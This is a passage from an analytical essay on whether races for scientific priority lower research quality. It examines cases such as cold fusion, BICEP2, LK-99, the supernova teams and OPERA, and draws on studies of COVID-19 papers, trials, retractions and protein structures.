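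People playing alone drew about 14 samples, while in pairs the player who stopped first had drawn about 4. Much of this drop may come from the rules of the game, because sampling ended as soon as the less patient player stopped. If solitary players varied as widely as the waiting times between random events, the lower of two players' numbers would average about 7 even if a rival had no effect. The rival would then account for only about 3 of the 10-sample drop. It would account for more if solitary players were more alike. In an earlier version of the game by Phillips and colleagues, which Frey describes, competition cut the typical number of samples from 18 to 1.

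How much players lost by stopping early depended on the payouts they had not yet seen. Frey used three types of problem. In the "kind" version, payouts varied little and a couple of samples were enough to find the better option. In the two "wicked" versions, one option occasionally produced an extreme payout that greatly changed its average, so a small sample could make the worse option look better. Players needed the most samples in the extremely wicked version.

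| Players who chose the better option | Alone | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 90% | 83% |
| Moderately wicked | 89% | 74% |
| Extremely wicked | 74% | 62% |

The loss was smallest when people could learn nearly everything from a brief look. Similarly, a scientist who skips a check will probably have found any common, obvious errors already, but a rare and serious error may show up only in that check.

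People with a rival also knew roughly what they were giving up. They rated the importance of choosing before the other player at 70 out of 100, but when asked whether choosing first or getting the better option mattered more, most leaned toward the better option. Being left with the remaining option made them 13 percentage points more likely to stop first in the next round.

Frey doesn't treat all of this haste as a mistake. He compared the time each player spent sampling with the reward that number of samples could be expected to bring. By that measure, most players with a rival stopped near the most efficient point, while solitary players in the kind version drew about 12 samples too many. Some of this efficiency came from the rules, because rivals had to wait for each other and each sample took longer. But solitary players drew about the same number of samples in all three versions, so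 they wasted time on the easy problems and still missed some of the extreme payouts in the hardest ones.

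## Did rivalry cause the famous premature announcements?

Players who guessed too early in these games lost a few cents. Critics of racing usually point to more serious mistakes, in which scientists announced a great discovery that other laboratories then failed to reproduce. Rivalry is to blame for such a mistake only if the team feared a competitor, skipped a check because of that fear, and the check would have caught the error. Cold fusion comes closest to meeting these conditions, but even in that case it is doubtful that the check would have caught the error.

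### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons, of the University of Utah, and Martin Fleischmann, of the University of Southampton, told a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion powers the sun and normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. Their jar held heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, and they ran an electric current through it between a platinum wire and a palladium rod. *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, published in Physics Today that June, reported their claim that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the palladium and producing heat at four times the rate they supplied power. They also claimed to have detected neutrons, which fusion should release, but a billion times too few to account for the heat.

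Their rival was Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University. He had been looking for fusion in metals since 1986 and claimed a far weaker effect, with neutrons but no heat. In the spring of 1989, Jones and two colleagues wrote a history of the affair, which Kowalski (2004) made public in *Jones's manuscript on history of cold fusion at BYU*. According to this history, which gives only their side, Jones learned of the Utah work in September 1988, when the US Department of Energy asked him to review Pons and Fleischmann's grant proposal. He recommended funding it and suggested that the two groups cooperate.

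Pons and Fleischmann visited Jones's laboratory on 23 February 1989. They agreed to return three days later with a working cell for both teams to test with Brigham Young's neutron detector, but they never brought it. Jones had told them he was about to publish. At a meeting on 6 March, attended by the presidents of both universities, the Utah scientists said they would prefer to work quietly for up to another eighteen months. Jones was due to speak at an American Physical Society meeting on 4 May and wouldn't cancel. The two sides agreed to submit papers simultaneously, on a date later set as 24 March, and to say nothing in public before then.

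Pons and Fleischmann had sent a paper to the *Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry* by 11 March, and their university held its press conference the day before the planned joint submission. When a reporter asked whether anyone else was doing such work, a Utah vice-president said he knew of no such experiments. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* confirms the plan for joint submission and the earlier paper. It adds that Pons and Fleischmann also sent a shorter version to *Nature*, but when the editor asked for more details, they said they were too busy and withdrew it.

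A letter and an attached statement from Pons also show a fear of losing credit. In the letter, sent to the Department of Energy on 15 March, Pons (1989) complained that he and Fleischmann had to submit a paper with Jones the following Friday, so they had to spend "every available moment" on the research. In the statement, he said they were concerned with finishing their paper and "obtaining any credit to which we are entitled."

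Both men later said that they had opposed the press conference and agreed to it only when patent attorneys called it necessary, according to Deseret News' *2 aim to set record straight* (1991). They admitted that they had written the paper "in a hurry" and said that the journal then brought publication forward, leaving them no time to correct the paper's mistakes. *An interview with Martin Fleischmann* (Kowalski, 2005) reproduces a 2004 letter, taken from a book sympathetic to cold fusion, in which Fleischmann wrote that he had wanted to delay publication until September 1990. That date, eighteen months after the March meeting, supports Jones's account of what the Utah scientists asked for.

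The university's president, Chase Peterson, rejected the charge that Utah had bypassed peer review. He wrote to the Secretary of Energy that the journal had reviewed and accepted the paper before the announcement (Peterson, 1990). According to the book, the journal accepted it on 22 March, only eleven days after submission.

These accounts agree that someone was in a hurry but disagree about who. If Fleischmann is right, the university hurried to secure a patent and the scientists went along. That would still be a race against Jones, but over money as much as scientific credit. In Hill and Stein's model, haste is greatest when second place is worth nothing, and the runner-up in a patent race usually gets nothing.

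### Would eighteen more months have helped?

The clearest sign of haste was the evidence for neutrons. When water captures a neutron, it emits a gamma ray with a particular energy, and Pons and Fleischmann published a graph with a peak near that energy. The American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989) lists three faults that physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found when they tried to reproduce the measurement. The peak was narrower than the detector could have produced, it lacked the bump that scattering inside a detector always adds, and the neutron rate calculated from it was 40 times too high.

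By early May, Pons and Fleischmann had told colleagues that they no longer trusted these measurements. The test they missed in February used a detector built to identify fusion neutrons by their energy, so it might well have exposed the mistake before they published it.

More time would probably not have made them give up the claim about heat. They had already worked on it for five years. At the physicists' meeting in May, the Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis described how a badly placed thermometer or an unstirred solution could make a cell seem to produce extra heat, but Pons stood by the heat measurements. In 1991 he and Fleischmann told the Deseret News that by June 1990 they could bring their cells to the boil every time. June 1990 was fifteen months into the eighteen they had wanted, and they had become more confident. *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (Goodstein, 1994) reports that they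 were still working on cold fusion in France in 1993. Without Jones, they might have published better radiation data, or none, and still announced a source of energy that nobody else could reproduce.

Jones's record also weakens the case that haste was to blame. He stopped in 1986 to build a better detector, and in August 1988 a colleague persuaded him to do more experiments before publishing. His result still fared little better than the Utah claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold Fusion Dispute Boils; Panelists Ridicule Claims* reported that a panel of physicists dismissed the Utah claim in early May 1989 but reserved judgment on his. By November, however, experiments sensitive enough to detect neutrons at levels well below those he had reported had found none.

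Other scientists quickly rejected the main claim. Goodstein, a Caltech physicist and a friend of the leading critics, thinks it had been discredited by 1 May, less than six weeks after the press conference. The Department of Energy's expert panel took until November. Its report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), attributed Utah's gamma-ray peak to a fault in the apparatus and found no convincing evidence that the reported heat came from a nuclear process. The panel did not say that every claim had been disproved. It estimated that American laboratories had spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments.

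### BICEP2 and the dust

In March 2014 a team using BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced signs of gravitational waves from the birth of the universe. Many cosmologists believe that the universe expanded enormously in its first fraction of a second. This expansion should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarization of the oldest light in the sky. Cosmologists express the strength of the waves as a ratio, *r*, which is zero if there are none. *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (2014) reports a value of 0.20 and rejects zero at seven standard deviations, before any allowance for dust.

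Dust in our galaxy also produces B-modes. Astronomers can separate the two signals by observing at several frequencies, because dust shines more brightly at higher ones, but BICEP2 observed at only one. The European satellite Planck had mapped the polarization of the whole sky at seven frequencies, including one at which dust dominates. The Planck team was therefore the BICEP2 team's obvious competitor and had the data that the BICEP2 team most needed, but it had not yet released them for the patch of sky that BICEP2 observed. Teams using other telescopes at the South Pole and in Chile were looking for the same signal.

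The BICEP2 team relied on models of the dust instead. According to a story that circulated widely that spring, the team had taken one of its estimates from a slide that a Planck scientist had shown at a conference. The scientific papers support part of this story. The cosmologists Michael Mortonson and Uroš Seljak cite a 2013 Planck conference talk in their reanalysis, *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes including dust polarization* (2014). In *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* (2014), Flauger, Hill and Spergel redid the estimate from the same Planck data that the BICEP2 team had used.

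Flauger and colleagues corrected for light in the Planck data that did not come from dust. Dividing the polarized light by a total that includes this other light makes dust seem less polarized than it is. The strength of the B-modes rises with the square of the polarization, so dust that is 1.5 times as polarized as a team assumes produces 2.25 times the signal. Even after the correction, Flauger and colleagues could estimate the dust signal only to within a factor of about three, and they concluded that BICEP2's data alone were not enough to distinguish dust from gravitational waves.

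This criticism appeared in May, about two months after the announcement. In September, Planck scientists published their measurements of the dust. *Constraint on the primordial gravitational waves from the joint analysis of BICEP2* (2014) points out that the dust was about as bright as BICEP2's entire signal. The two teams then combined their data. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015), which appeared within a year of the announcement, reports strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves. In 2021, BICEP2's successor experiments put *r* below 0.036, less than a fifth of the original value.

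The BICEP2 team finished observing in 2012 and took more than a year to analyze the data, and the pattern it measured really was in the sky, so it was not careless in the ordinary sense. Its mistake was announcing a cosmic origin without waiting for Planck's dust measurements, which came out six months later. A team that expected Planck, or anyone else, to announce the same signal first would have had a strong reason not to wait. But this motive is an inference from the team's position, since physics papers do not record their authors' fears and these contain nothing as direct as Pons's letter.

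In both cases the rival could have supplied the missing check, since Jones had the neutron detector and Planck had the dust maps. The BICEP2 team could have worked alone for years and still lacked measurements at other frequencies, whereas in economists' models a team can always check its result if it takes the time. Planck could not have settled the question alone either, because its measurements of that patch of sky were about 14 times less sensitive than BICEP2's. Rivalry may therefore do harm by keeping people who need each other's data from sharing it, even when nobody works any faster.

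### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, researchers in South Korea posted two preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, within hours of each other. Both described a gray-black compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen called LK-99. The researchers claimed that it was a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance, at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 400 kelvins, hotter than boiling water. All known superconductors need extreme cold or extreme pressure. The evidence included a sharp drop in resistance and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

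The compound was easy to make, and other laboratories immediately tried to make it. About a week later, Kumar, Karn and Awana in New Delhi reported in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023) that their sample was not superconducting at room temperature. In August, *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023) offered an explanation for the drop in resistance. The samples contained copper sulfide, an impurity whose resistance changes with its crystal structure near the temperature at which LK-99 had seemed to become superconducting. The researchers found this by measuring copper sulfide by itself, a check that the Korean group could have made before posting. By November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) could state with confidence that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor.

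LK-99 is the weakest of the three cases for blaming a rival laboratory, because no other laboratory seems to have been working on the compound. If there was a race, it was probably inside the group. Two preprints appeared on the same day, the first with three authors and the second with six, and only two people were named on both. This suggests a dispute over credit, but it doesn't show that anyone cut an experiment short because of it.

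Haste is better documented among the laboratories that tested the claim. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* describes most of the published experiments as done "in haste" in the first few weeks. Some were confusing, and one group reported zero resistance at a much lower temperature, 110 kelvins. But the competition to be among the first to confirm or refute LK-99 also corrected the original error within weeks, whether or not competition had caused it.

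### A race that got the right answer

Two teams raced through the 1990s to measure how the expansion of the universe was changing. Saul Perlmutter's Supernova Cosmology Project began in 1988, and Brian Schmidt and his colleagues formed the High-Z Supernova Search Team in 1994 to compete with it. Both looked for type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can work out, and judged their distance by how faint they appeared. Nearly everyone expected gravity to be slowing the expansion.

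Both teams found that distant supernovae were about 0.25 magnitudes too dim for a slowing universe, according to the review *Dark Energy and the Accelerating Universe* (2008). This was about a fifth less light than expected, which implied that the expansion was speeding up. The teams reported the result in 1998, and leaders of both shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Alex Filippenko, who worked first with Perlmutter's team and then mainly with Schmidt's High-Z team, argues in *Einstein's Biggest Blunder?* that the rivalry made both teams more careful. If one team allowed for a possible bias and the other did not, he writes, the second "would look bad." Each team's result also made the other's easier to believe. *The acceleration of the Universe in the light of supernovae* (2013), a history from the High-Z side, says that Perlmutter's independent measurement gave the finding significant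 credibility.

Winners tend to remember their competition kindly. Another participant, Goldhaber (2009), in *The Acceleration of the Expansion of the Universe*, offers his history of Perlmutter's project only "as I saw it" and expects colleagues to recall it differently. But Filippenko's explanation is plausible. The teams were measuring the same quantity in the same way, and each knew that the other would soon publish, so a careless result would have been exposed within months. Pons and Fleischmann had less reason to fear correction by Jones, because he was measuring neutrons and could not show that their heat measurements were wrong.

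The models of priority races leave out the possibility that a rival will expose a scientist's mistakes. In Hill and Stein's model, a rival can only take her credit. A rival who can also expose her mistakes gives her a reason to check her work as well as a reason to hurry. Which reason is stronger will depend on how soon the rival's result would reveal an error and how badly that would hurt her.

### Errors without a rival

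In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, had traveled faster than light. The neutrinos had covered 730 kilometers from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector"* (2011) quotes the original claim that they exceeded the speed of light by 7.4 kilometers per second, which would have put them about 60 billionths of a second ahead of light on arrival.

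OPERA's physicists had no obvious competitor. They had analyzed 15,223 neutrino events collected over three years, with about ten times the precision of earlier accelerator experiments. They presented the result as an anomaly rather than a discovery. The main cause of the anomaly was a badly connected optical fiber in the timing system. In May 2012, eight months after the announcement, the team repeated the measurement with a specially prepared beam. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports that the neutrinos' travel time then differed from light's by 0.6 billionths of a second, with an uncertainty of about 3 billionths.

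Scientists can also hurry without a rival. In April 1989 Francesco Scaramuzzi's group at Frascati, near Rome, tried its own version of cold fusion, using titanium shavings in deuterium gas. According to Goodstein, a longtime friend and collaborator of Scaramuzzi's, the group saw a second burst of neutrons on 17 April. Scaramuzzi told the head of his laboratory, gave a seminar to other scientists the same day and spoke to the press the next morning, with government ministers beside him. His agency had gone four months without a budget and was borrowing to pay its staff. Within days, parliament approved the budget and Scaramuzzi received a long-delayed promotion. The Department of Energy's panel later learned from Frascati that nobody there had been able to confirm the neutrons.

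Scaramuzzi had at most a day to check the second burst, less time than Pons and Fleischmann had after learning that Jones would publish. Nothing in Goodstein's account suggests that Scaramuzzi feared being scooped. He had caught the interest of an agency that badly needed good news. If a competing laboratory had been involved, a historian might easily have blamed the rush on rivalry instead.

### Why a list of failures cannot give a rate

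People remember these announcements because they were important and wrong, and important work attracts rivals whether it is right or wrong. In Hill and Stein's survey, structural biologists estimated a 72 percent chance of a rival for a project likely to appear in a leading journal. If that figure held for all important claims, about seven in ten famous errors would involve a rival even if rivalry did no harm.

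Suppose instead that having a rival doubles the chance of a serious error. The share of famous errors with a rival would then rise only from 72 to 84 percent. A historian would need about a hundred famous errors, chosen without regard to whether there was a rival, to tell the two possibilities apart reliably. Three cases are too few, especially when writers chose them to illustrate the dangers of racing.

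The successes are also harder to see. If 4 percent of hurried claims and 2 percent of the others were wrong, hurrying would have doubled the error rate, yet 96 of 100 hurried teams would still have been right. Few people would investigate which checks those 96 had skipped. Pons's letter is public because his claim collapsed in a dispute that drew in two universities and a federal department. A scientist who wrote the same letter and turned out to be right would probably have kept it private.

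A well-documented case can still show how rivalry affects a team. Two scientists at Utah wanted eighteen more months but published within weeks because a competitor was about to speak, and they included a measurement that they soon disowned. Dates and letters support this account, which matches the mechanism in the models. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to list claims before anyone knew which would hold up, record which teams had reason to fear a rival, and then compare how often those teams' claims failed with how often other teams' claims did.

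## What did the rush of COVID-19 research do to its quality?

Early in 2020, thousands of scientists turned to the same virus. Researchers have since compared whole batches of the resulting papers with ordinary ones. The comparisons can show whether the work was worse, but they can't easily show why, because the fear of being scooped was only one of three pressures at the time. Scientists may have feared that a rival would take the credit. Patients were also dying, so scientists had reason to hurry even if nobody else was working on their question. And journals reviewed papers much faster than usual, so they may have let through work that they would normally have sent back.

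Hill and Stein's model of a priority race accounts for urgency through *r*, the rate at which delay reduces the value of a result. In the earlier illustration, *r* was 0.1 a year. If it were 1, a result would lose nearly two-thirds of its value by arriving a year late, and a scientist with no rival would stop after 0.69 years instead of 2.40. Her work would reach a quality of 0.50 instead of 0.91, lower than in the earlier case where a likely rival threatened to take all the credit. Adding a rival who would leave her half the winner's credit lowers quality by a further 0.06, compared with 0.17 when *r* is 0.1. With *r* at 1, the loss rises to 0.17 if the two must have started within three months of each other, as laboratories may have done when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. We would therefore expect quality to fall during the pandemic with or without rivalry.

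Surveys don't establish whether fear of being scooped drove scientists during the pandemic. In *Evaluation of psychological stress in scientific researchers during the 2019–2020 COVID-19 outbreak*, researchers in China named competition among peers and lack of experimental progress as their two main sources of pressure. Because they cited lack of progress, many were probably worried about projects that the outbreak had interrupted rather than research on the virus. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on perceived publication pressure* measured general pressure to publish, not fear of a rival. Among 1,020 academics in Canada, 44 percent agreed that the pandemic had increased this pressure in their field and 20 percent disagreed.

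### The same journals a year earlier

Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, searched for every clinical study of the disease that had appeared in English by 14 May 2020. They scored 686 papers with standard checklists. For 539 of them, they found a control by going back twelve months in the same journal and taking the first paper with the same study design. About half of the pairs were case series, which describe a group of patients without a comparison group.

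| | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median days from submission to acceptance | 13 | 110 |
| Case series, score out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies, score out of 8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies, score out of 8 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Diagnostic studies at low risk of bias | 23% | 45% |

The COVID-19 papers scored worse than the controls for every study design, but some of the difference comes from the newness of the disease. One item on the checklists is whether the researchers followed their patients for long enough. Nobody in April 2020 could have followed a COVID-19 patient for a year, even with little competition. Among the case series, 57 percent of the COVID-19 papers met this standard, compared with 97 percent of the controls. That item accounts for about 40 percent of the gap between the case series and about 30 percent of the gap between the cohort studies,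 which follow groups of people over time.

Other faults were avoidable. Among the papers that weren't case series, researchers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed for 1.5 percent of those on COVID-19 and 11.5 percent of the controls. The COVID-19 researchers had also selected their patients less carefully. Asia and Oceania produced 70 percent of the COVID-19 papers but only 31 percent of the controls. That difference probably doesn't explain the gap in quality, since COVID-19 papers from that region scored no worse than those from Europe.

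Among the COVID-19 papers, case series and cohort studies that journals accepted in less than 13 days scored lower for quality than those accepted later. That period is how long the journals took, not how long the scientists spent on the research. Hasty review may have let weak papers through, but editors may also have rushed to publish the earliest reports because doctors had no other evidence. COVID-19 papers in higher-impact journals scored higher. If scientists had been careless mainly because they wanted to get into the most prestigious journals, we might have expected lower scores there, although those journals can also choose from more submissions.

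Jung and colleagues warn that a checklist score doesn't show whether a study's conclusions are right. They also expected COVID-19 research to improve after its first months, so their results describe only the start of the pandemic.

The disruption of 2020 may have lowered the quality of all medical research, so a comparison with the previous year cannot show whether COVID-19 papers were especially weak. *Following the science?* instead compares COVID-19 papers with papers on other subjects published in the same months in *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 33 percent of the 54 COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, compared with 73 percent of the others. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* also reports lower quality for COVID-19 papers than for others in the same leading journals and period. These comparisons suggest that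 the problem was specific to COVID-19 research, but they cannot separate the effect of competition from that of urgency or fast review.

### Too many trials, too few patients

Researchers registered a very large number of drug trials in the first months, and many were too small to show whether the drug worked. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* covers the trials registered by 3 April 2020. Even the randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, had a median planned enrollment of 134 patients for treatment. If 20 percent of patients die without a drug and the drug prevents a quarter of those deaths, a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. With 134 in each group, the chance is about 19 percent.

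Many of these trials also tested the same drug. By 26 April, 218 registered trials of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, were under way or finished, according to *Open science saves lives*. If each had recruited 134 patients, they would have enrolled about 29,000 people, enough for 16 trials of adequate size. The benefits reported in small trials often disappeared in larger trials that measured deaths. In February 2021, a Cochrane review of the pooled hydroxychloroquine trials concluded that the drug has little or no effect on the risk of death and that researchers should stop testing it, according to *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials*.

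*The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* reports that researchers had discontinued 17.3 percent of the interventional trials from the first surge of COVID-19 nearly two years later. Without the discontinuation rate for ordinary trials, this figure doesn't show that the pandemic made research waste worse, and the review describes such waste as a recurring problem.

Rivalry could have produced this pattern. In Hill and Stein's model, important questions attract more competitors, and in Tiokhin's simulations, competitors collect smaller samples. But a doctor who can recruit only from her own hospital will also plan a small trial, even if she doesn't fear being beaten. The reviews mostly attribute the pattern to a lack of coordination, and they don't compare the sizes of trials that had many competitors and trials that had few.

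### Counting retractions

Retraction counts are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* counts 26 retracted COVID-19 papers in July 2020 and 46 by December. *Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics*, using its own criteria, counts 138 by May 2022. The totals were bound to rise as scientists published more papers and journals had more time to find the bad ones.

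Furuse (2024) provides the best baseline in *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*. He examined 24.5 million papers published from 1999 to 2022 and found that COVID-19 papers did not have an especially high retraction rate compared with papers on other diseases. Cancer research had the highest rate.

Journals may still retract more papers from those years, but that is unlikely to make COVID-19 research look much worse compared with other research. Of the 138 retracted COVID-19 studies, 82 percent were retracted within six months of appearing, compared with 60 percent of 380 retracted studies on other subjects. Preprints, which are easy to withdraw, made up 37 of the 138 and none of the 380. Even if all 37 were withdrawn within six months, about 75 percent of the remaining COVID-19 papers were also retracted in that time. A count taken soon after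 publication therefore exaggerates how bad the COVID-19 papers were relative to others, because it includes a larger share of their eventual retractions.

Journals may have retracted COVID-19 papers quickly because so many people read them closely. Most papers with weak designs are never retracted, because weak evidence, such as a case series with too little follow-up, isn't a reason to withdraw a paper. The ordinary retraction rate of COVID-19 papers is therefore consistent with their low checklist scores.

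### Surgisphere

The most notorious retraction was of a study whose data nobody had checked. *The Lancet* published the study, which linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death, on 22 May 2020. It purportedly covered about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, using records from Surgisphere, a small American company run by one of the four authors. Within days of publication, the World Health Organization suspended its own trial of the drug.

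More than a hundred researchers then signed a letter questioning the data, which included more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. Surgisphere refused to show independent reviewers the full records. The other three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after it appeared, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on the company's data the same day. Jung and colleagues cite both among the high-profile retractions that may have damaged public trust in science.

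The missing check would not have taken long. A co-author or an editor could have insisted that someone outside the company examine the records, or called a few of the hospitals. Six more months of analyzing the same database would have produced a more polished paper with the same flaw, and the scrutiny that exposed the flaw was as hurried as the paper's publication. Urgency helps to explain why two leading journals accepted such convenient data and why the paper changed policy so fast, but competition with rivals isn't needed to explain any of these events.

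### Hurried protein structures

Protein structures offer a closer comparison with Hill and Stein's evidence. *Structural biology and public health response to biomedical threats* reports that Zihe Rao's group at Tsinghua University crystallized the virus's main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce, within a few days. The group deposited the structure within two weeks of the release of the virus's genome. Many teams worked on the same enzyme because a drug that blocked it might stop the infection. If racing makes structures less accurate, we might expect to see that effect in the structures of this enzyme.

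Jaskolski, Dauter and colleagues (2021), in *Crystallographic models of SARS-CoV-2 3CLpro*, checked 81 structures of the enzyme from the first months of the pandemic and rebuilt those that needed it. Some models lacked a water molecule involved in the enzyme's chemistry, although it was plainly visible in the data. In others, the original researchers had placed a drug molecule where they hoped to find it, without good evidence that it was there. Overall, though, Jaskolski and colleagues judged the misinterpretation less severe than what several earlier checks of structures had found.

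The structures also look respectable by the usual measures of quality. Rao's first structure had a resolution of 2.16 angstroms and an R-free of 0.235, almost exactly the average for X-ray structures in the Protein Data Bank. The 81 structures had an average resolution of 1.83 angstroms, better than the archive's 2.13. But crystallographers had already spent years studying a 96 percent identical enzyme from the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, which helped these teams work quickly without producing crude structures.

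In *Improving SARS-CoV-2 structures*, Croll, Williams and colleagues (2021) looked for errors they could prove and that could mislead people designing drugs or vaccines. They found such errors in seven early structures of viral proteins. In one, the original researchers had modeled a chloride ion as zinc, which has the opposite charge. The depositor agreed it was a mistake the day after he received an email about it, and the archive released a corrected version two weeks later.

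A more serious error affected the machinery that copies the virus's genes. Along one stretch of the protein chain, the model had every amino acid nine places out of position, including three that touch the RNA. Haste over COVID-19 did not create this error, which came from a structure of the 2003 virus that another team had released in May 2019. The teams that reused that structure in 2020 missed the error, possibly because they were hurrying. After Croll and colleagues pointed it out and the depositors fixed it, five of the next six structures of this machinery were free of it.

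Grabowski, Macnar and colleagues (2021) report in *Rapid response to emerging biomedical challenges and threats* that fewer than 1 percent of the crystal structures needed significant reinterpretation. The archive held nearly 1,000 structures related to the virus by February 2021, but hundreds were near-duplicates from automated searches for molecules that might stick to a protein. Among 25 structures of the papain-like protease, one of the virus's enzymes, one had significant errors and four had moderate ones. Seven of the nine structures with significant errors were of the main protease, and those seven made up at most about 9 percent of its individually determined structures. The main protease probably also drew the most competition, but there were too few errors to establish a link between the two.

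It is also unclear how these rates compare with the usual rates. *Errors in structural biology are not the exception* (Gao, Thorn and Thorn, 2023) describes measurement and modeling errors throughout the archive. A fair test would have the same experts examine ordinary structures just as closely.

The first structure of the papain-like protease shows that scientists can hurry without racing each other. Hill and Stein had treated structural genomics groups as having less reason to race, yet one such group, the Center for Structural Genomics of Infectious Diseases, rushed out a poor structure in March 2020. X-rays had damaged the crystals, and only 57 percent of the expected measurements were usable. The archive released the structure ten days after the center deposited it, so other laboratories could use it without waiting for a paper. A far sharper structure followed within about five weeks,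 and researchers used one or both of these structures as starting models for 17 of the next 23. Grabowski and colleagues conclude that "rapid but imperfect deposition is a winning strategy."

The strategy worked because better structures replaced the early ones, but some groups running computer searches for drugs relied on the poor first structure and missed the corrections that experts had posted. Croll and colleagues recommend releasing unchecked structures only in emergencies, partly because volunteers would seldom give an ordinary protein so much attention.

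### How RECOVERY was both fast and reliable

British researchers showed that a clinical trial could be both fast and rigorous. RECOVERY, which tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, began recruiting nine days after its organizers submitted their plan, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* reports that within 98 days the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators. RECOVERY also showed that hydroxychloroquine did not work. *Clinical trial results in context* analyzes 38,510 RECOVERY participants in England alone, more than the 218 hydroxychloroquine trials would have enrolled in total at 134 patients each.

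RECOVERY's organizers saved time by asking very little of the hospitals. They followed the example of ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments whose designers minimized the work of enrolling patients so that busy wards could take part, according to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*. In RECOVERY, a doctor filled in a short online form, and a computer assigned the treatment at random. Staff completed one more form when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days, and national health records supplied much of the remaining data.

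Every hospital in the RECOVERY trial followed the same protocol, which compared several treatments at once. The trial began with four drugs and a group receiving usual care. Four separate trials would have needed eight groups of patients, but sharing a comparison group reduced this to five. At 906 patients per group, that design would need 2,718 fewer patients. The organizers could also drop a drug that failed and add another without setting up a new trial, and they eventually tested at least eleven treatments.

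A University of Oxford team ran the RECOVERY trial at 177 British hospital organizations with support from a publicly funded research network, according to *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*. No single hospital could have recruited so many patients so quickly. *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century*, a joint opinion from four heart associations, contrasts RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's similar Solidarity trial with the many smaller trials that collected more data about each patient. The smaller trials often measured how soon patients improved rather than whether they survived, and had too few patients to show clearly whether treatments affected deaths.

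RECOVERY gave up some of the usual precautions. Doctors and patients knew who was receiving which drug, which can bias judgments about whether someone feels better but is much less likely to bias a count of deaths. The organizers also announced major results before journals had reviewed them. But they still assigned treatments at random and enrolled large numbers of patients, which protected the main result from bias and chance. RECOVERY saved time by removing work that added little to the answer and spreading the rest across many hospitals. Hill and Stein's model leaves out both of these ways to finish sooner.

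RECOVERY's success shows that urgent research can still be good, but it doesn't show that rivalry is harmless. Doctors who might have run competing trials contributed patients to a shared one instead, so RECOVERY may have worked partly because it reduced competition. The studies that compared the poorer papers of 2020 with other research couldn't separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of urgency, fast review and a new disease, so they don't show that rivalry made the papers worse. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to compare the quality of work on equally urgent COVID-19 questions that attracted different numbers of teams.

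## Is the speed worth the loss of care?

Racing seems to make some protein structures worse, but it also makes them available sooner. A scientist with no rival might produce a better structure, but others would have to wait longer for it. Whether science would gain from less racing depends on what the priority rule contributes and how much effort it takes to repair hurried work.

### The case for the rule

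Anyone can use a finding once it is public, so society gains most when discoverers share their findings quickly. But a discoverer may prefer to keep a finding secret and exploit it herself. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, analyzed how scientists' desire for reputation shapes their behavior. Drawing on that work, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe the priority rule as an incentive to disclose. A scientist can claim credit only by publishing, and the longer she waits, the more likely someone else is to claim it. According to *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, this urgency to disclose distinguishes scientists from technologists, who want to earn private income from their discoveries.

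The rule also encourages people to work hard, since coming first is rewarded more than coming second. But Hill and Stein note that Dasgupta and David themselves warned that competition for priority could lead researchers to misbehave.

Philosophers have defended the rule for a different reason, that it spreads scientists over different approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. All of them know that X-rays are more likely to work, so if each chooses the better method, nobody builds models. If X-rays can't reveal the structure but a model could, the chemists never find it.

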